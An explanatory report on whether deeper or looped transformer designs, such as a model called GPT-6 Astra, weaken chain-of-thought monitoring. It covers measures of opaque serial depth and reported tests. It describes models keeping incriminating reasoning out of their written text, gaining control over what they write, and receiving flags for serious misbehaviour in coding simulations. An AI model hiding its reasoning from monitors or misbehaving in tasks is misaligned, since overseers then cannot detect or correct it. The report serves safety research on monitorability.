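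One kind of looped design could break the depth limit. Attention reads stored vectors, called keys and values, from earlier positions. To save memory, a model that loops ten times might have room to store these vectors for only five loops, so that loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. Loop 1 at the next position would then read what loop 6 stored. Information could pass from late loops to early ones at every new position, so a longer text would allow a longer chain of steps, even if the text were filler. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra works like this. The developers of the looped model Nanbeige4.2-3B found that sharing stored keys and values between loops made their model worse.

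OpenAI attributes Astra's unwritten reasoning to the model's greater intelligence. Subramani objects that this explains nothing unless some mechanism lets the model retrieve and combine more facts in a row. But better training could provide such a mechanism without changing the architecture, perhaps by storing facts in more accessible layers or teaching the model to recall them using fewer layers. Raschka also thinks Astra's general success comes more from its training methods and data than from looping.

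Earlier models give this view some support. Well before Astra, accuracy on two-hop questions had risen from under 10% for GPT-4 to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro, though Google hasn't published Gemini's architecture either. But general ability and unwritten recall don't always rise together, since Opus 4 did better on Greenblatt's chains than the newer Opus 4.5.

Astra's overall lead is also modest. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Astra scores 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and Sol scores 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Points on this index don't translate into numbers of hops, so a four-point lead over Sol could still go with a threefold lead on long calculations. Fable 5.1 would be a more useful comparison. If general ability is the cause, Fable 5.1 should come close to Astra on multi-hop questions. If it fell far behind,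 looping or some other difference in design or training would become more likely, but models from different companies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Only OpenAI could run the cleaner experiment of training Astra with and without loops, on the same data and at the same total depth.

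## Depth limits and the need to reason in writing

GPT-6 Astra can work through longer chains of reasoning without writing them down. This matters for safety because AI developers look for signs of misbehaviour in what their models write before answering, and a model that can do more reasoning unwritten gives them less to check. Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that the transformer's limited depth helps preserve this monitoring because it forces models to write out long reasoning.

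### Why long reasoning has to appear in the text

A hard task requires working memory to keep intermediate results until a later step uses them. Within a forward pass, results can only move up the layers, so when a chain has more dependent steps than the layers can carry out, the model has to write intermediate results as tokens. The text then contains information that the model is using.

People also have to be able to understand that information. Korbak and colleagues expect this by default, because models learn from human writing to use words much as people do, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it. Training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't directly reward legible reasoning, so heavy use of it could make the text drift away from ordinary language.

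The argument also assumes that the most dangerous tasks are hard enough to need long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for harms that involve planning ahead while avoiding detection, but they leave the question open. As people trust AI systems with more important work, some harmful actions may take hardly any reasoning.

Models often write out steps they don't need to. When asked for the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, a model may begin with "Tesla died at 86" even if it could name radon immediately. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. Both help a monitor, but further training could remove a propensity without making the model less capable. Nobody knows how much monitoring's success so far depends on each.

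A model that has to reason in writing can still leave some steps out of the text. Suppose a task needs 1,000 dependent lookups and the model can do five in one forward pass. It needs at least 200 passes, so it has to pass intermediate results through at least 199 written tokens, but the text might record only every fifth result. Korbak and colleagues warn that the written reasoning could look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the activations.

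### Counting operations between readable points

Researchers need a measure of depth that works for any model design so they can say how long a chain of reasoning must be before a model has to write out steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through a step people can read.

If everything a system does is treated as one large circuit, its opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one readable point to another with no readable point in between. Readable points include the tokens of the prompt and the answer. When an ordinary transformer writes a thousand tokens, each token ends the path, so the opaque serial depth is that of a single forward pass.

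The depth of the stretch between readable points, which computes some function f, is:

Depth(f) = minimum over circuits C of (length of the longest path in C)

The minimum is taken over all circuits that compute f and have size polynomial in the number of parameters. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one. It may also apply a function to a single number if the function is smooth apart from a few breaks. Each gate can add only two numbers, so adding n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ levels.

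Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The hidden neurons apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights in parallel (1), adds the four products in pairs (2) and applies ReLU (1), for a depth of 4.
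- The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network performs 47 operations, but no chain of dependent operations is longer than nine.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is usually infeasible, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google:

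| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth | Bound divided by layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

In the 1B model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the last 512 tokens and have a depth of 169 each. The other four attend to the whole context and have a depth of 181 each at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Reading in the tokens and producing the output add 48, so the total depth is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490 operations. Doubling the context length adds only eight operations to this total.

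Each of these operations does much less than a step of reasoning. By the same calculation, nearly half of the 169 operations in a layer rescale vectors, and many of the others are rounds of addition inside a single matrix multiplication. The layers of Gemma 3 27B have a combined depth of over 11,000 operations, but a model may need several layers to recall one fact.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in a few seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are 27–29% higher than the ones they calculated by hand. For a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, it gave 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They suggest that mixture-of-experts designs probably have less depth than ordinary ones. But their example also had fewer layers (28, compared with Gemma's 48) and a context of only 512 tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate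 the effect of the experts.

### How depth grows in other designs

The measure is most useful for comparing designs that differ in what they pass from one step to the next. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the width of the activations and T is the number of tokens. The last column gives the value of each expression for L = 80, D = 8,192 and T = 131,072, with 1,000 steps of latent reasoning where they apply. These values leave out constant factors, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

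| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a written chain of thought | L × (log T + log D) | 2,400 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 1.7 million |
| Continuous latent chain of thought | L × number of latent steps × (log T + log D) | 2.4 million |

In a recurrent network, a path can follow the running summary through the whole text, as well as go up through the layers, without passing through a written token. In a continuous latent chain of thought, the model feeds back vectors instead of words, and each step adds the depth of a full forward pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that people can't read these vectors, though they note that tools such as the logit lens might make some of them readable.

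A system that stores activations in a permanent memory and reads them back has no depth limit in terms of L, D and T, because each reading can build on all the earlier ones. Text diffusion models, which draft a whole passage at once and revise it repeatedly, have the depth of only one pass if every draft counts as readable. But a readable draft isn't always an explanation. If one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next gives 7, a reader learns that the model's best guess changed but not why.

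### What counts as a readable step

All these results depend on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that partly to judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a stricter rule. A point in the computation counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- The model learned in pretraining to produce ordinary human material there, such as text, code or images.
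- Its possible outputs are tokens that got their meaning from that pretraining, apart from a few with fixed meanings, such as the one that marks the end of a text.
- Developers haven't altered the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data.

They call the resulting measure NLS depth, for depth between points rooted in natural language. Developers can calculate it before training a model, because it depends only on the architecture, the training plan and how they intend to run the model. The disadvantage is that it stays the same even if later training makes the chain of thought unintelligible.

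The choice of rule can greatly change the measured depth. Some experimental models feed back a weighted mixture of several possible next tokens instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the mixture as readable because it consists of ordinary tokens, but Sheffield and colleagues wouldn't, because such mixtures never appeared in the model's pretraining. After 1,000 steps, the depth is that of one forward pass under the first rule and 1,000 times as much under the second.

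#### A formula for ordinary transformers

For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a context of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Most of the depth comes from long sums. Each layer has four sums over roughly the width of the residual stream, two in attention and two in the MLP, and attention also sums information from up to S positions. The 17 accounts for a shorter sum inside each attention head, the extra width of the MLP, and a few single operations.

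With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), the depth is 80 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 80 × 86 = 6,880. Doubling the number of layers would double this figure. Doubling the width would add less than 5%, and doubling the context just over 1%.

This figure isn't comparable with the Gemma bounds above, because the two papers use different gates. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, and cap the circuit at 10²⁶ gates. One gate can then do work that takes several of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' gates, such as multiplying two activations by fixed weights, adding the products and applying ReLU. Sheffield and colleagues also calculate most of the rescaling factors in parallel with other work. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound of 4,490 for the same model.

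A threshold stated in operations means little unless "operation" is defined. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* discusses a proposal to count a model as reasoning in text if no computational path that bypasses written text exceeds 100,000 serial operations. The proposal puts one forward pass of GPT-3 at about 400 operations, so the threshold would allow 250 loops. Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives about 8,000 operations for GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the same threshold would allow only 12 loops.

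#### Slow growth and sudden jumps

In open models, NLS depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If developers increase training compute fivefold each year and active parameters grow with the square root of compute, depth would grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and double about every three and a half years. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought above 17,000.

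Design changes such as looping or continuous latent reasoning can raise depth much faster, but not every recurrent design has a large effect. Although Mamba, an alternative to attention, normally carries a hidden state from token to token, a parallel calculation gives the same result with much less depth. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count Mamba as only moderately deeper than a similar transformer.

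The measure can also be misleadingly high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two long normalisation procedures in each of its 61 layers, and each procedure adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. But each procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't do any dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and suggest a better measure might give less weight to paths with very little computation.

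### Available depth and the need to write

Both measures give upper bounds on available depth. The safety argument depends on a low bound, which rules out long chains of unwritten reasoning whatever the model has learned. A high bound doesn't show that a model uses the available depth. In experiments on Llama and Qwen, many upper layers built little on one another, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to chain four recalled facts.

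In practice, then, models need to reason in writing long before the architecture requires it. This helps monitors now, but it depends on what models have learned, not on a fixed limit. Developers could train a model to do several of its written steps in one forward pass. This would shorten the text, but Sheffield and colleagues note that it would leave their measure, NLS depth, unchanged. A model's need for written reasoning could therefore fall while its opaque depth stays constant.

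The argument also depends on how much depth the tasks that worry people require, which may be much less than the number of steps a person would take. Some chains of a thousand steps need only about ten rounds when a model can join the links in pairs. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2025 position paper, asked experts in circuit complexity about this. He is quoted in *How concerned should we be* as saying they agree that a bound on depth has to be very low to rule out much. Irving thinks a bound in the hundreds, apparently counted in layers, offers no real protection.

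There are theoretical reasons to think that some useful tasks need depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a general planning problem that no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve, under widely held assumptions. Like the other circuit theorems, this doesn't settle whether 80 layers are enough for a plan of ordinary length. A complete safety argument would compare the depth a harmful task requires with the depth a model can use on it without writing. Researchers have only an upper bound on the depth a model can use, and nobody has established how much a realistic harmful task requires.

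For the same reason, Sheffield and colleagues present NLS depth as a complement to direct tests of monitoring and of unwritten reasoning. Developers can't run those tests until they have trained the model, and the results depend on how hard testers work to bring out the model's abilities.

### The dispute over Astra's depth

These questions became urgent in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make less of the model's thinking visible. The technique was looping, also called recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused and said the depth of Astra's computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

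Hashim (2026) points out in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. His reply implies that OpenAI has used it sparingly enough to keep long reasoning in the text. Several researchers on both sides had co-written the 2025 position paper on the problem (TNW, 2026). They include Pachocki and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the most prominent critics of the reported design.

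#### A small step or the start of a trend

The argument for not worrying about looping is that it adds depth in much the same way as extra layers do. *How concerned should we be* finds no reason why a 32-layer stack run twice should be harder to monitor than a 64-layer stack run once. It speculates that the looped stack might be slightly easier to monitor, because repeating the same weights restricts what the model can compute. Raschka adds that looping doesn't itself suppress written reasoning. More loops might reduce the number of tokens a model needs, but so might making the model larger.

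Greenblatt objects that Pachocki's figure describes only the current setting. Developers can't easily add layers to a finished model, but they may be able to run a loop more times. Pachocki's statement would still be true if OpenAI could later run the loop many more times with little or no extra training. Greenblatt also asks whether the design makes much greater depth a natural next step for future models. Kahn reports that several safety experts shared this concern and worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies adopting the method and taking it further.

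Published research doesn't settle whether very large numbers of loops are practical. The Huginn model, with 3.5 billion parameters, was trained with an average of 32 loops and could run 64. But Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, uses only two. Some designs also become unreliable when they run more loops than they did in training. All of these models are much smaller than frontier models, so they are weak evidence about what OpenAI could do with Astra.

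A factor of two is also less reassuring than it sounds, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Sheffield and colleagues consider it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. At the growth rate they estimate for ordinary transformers, depth would take about three and a half years to double and about five and a half to triple. Pachocki's statement doesn't define depth or give an exact figure, so it is also consistent with no increase at all.

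#### Lower monitorability and its causes

OpenAI's own tests confirmed that Astra's chain of thought reveals substantially less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more without written reasoning and had more control over what it wrote. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the findings about avoiding detection come largely from tests that instructed the model to do so. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower count is encouraging, but it is harder to be sure that a monitor has caught everything when the chain of thought reveals less.

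OpenAI found no sign in its tests that Astra hides essential reasoning in text about something else, which supports part of the written-reasoning argument. OpenAI infers that the risk may lie mostly in tasks the model can do without a chain of thought. If so, written reasoning is still informative when a model needs it, but Astra needs it for fewer tasks.

OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether the architecture contributed to the decline. Pachocki had already said that monitorability was getting worse for reasons unrelated to architectural changes. OpenAI says in the system card that it is quite confident these changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That control increased especially during reinforcement learning, while the model practised solving tasks, so training evidently played a part.

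OpenAI's statement, however, covers only the model's control over its written reasoning, not its ability to reason without writing. OpenAI also found that the two were correlated, and extra depth is one possible cause of better unwritten reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause of the lower monitorability is unclear, but the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

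A rough calculation shows why Sheffield and colleagues don't dismiss depth. *How concerned should we be* cites experiments on open models suggesting that 1.3 times as many layers lets a model do tasks twice as long without writing, with length measured in human working time. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of this length for maths rose nearly ninefold from Sol to Astra, or a little over three doublings. At that rate, about 2.3 times as many layers would account for the whole increase, which is within the range Sheffield and colleagues consider possible. But the rate of 1.3 is uncertain, partly because the open models differed in more than depth, and repeating layers may help less than adding new ones. The calculation therefore shows only that depth could be a large part of the explanation.

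More disclosure would narrow the disagreement. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculating both the same way. Redwood Research has proposed that companies also publish how they would identify designs that allow much more latent reasoning, what evidence would persuade them that such a design is still monitorable, and how they would weigh monitorability against performance. According to Kahn, Pachocki has said that OpenAI will share more details of Astra's architecture.
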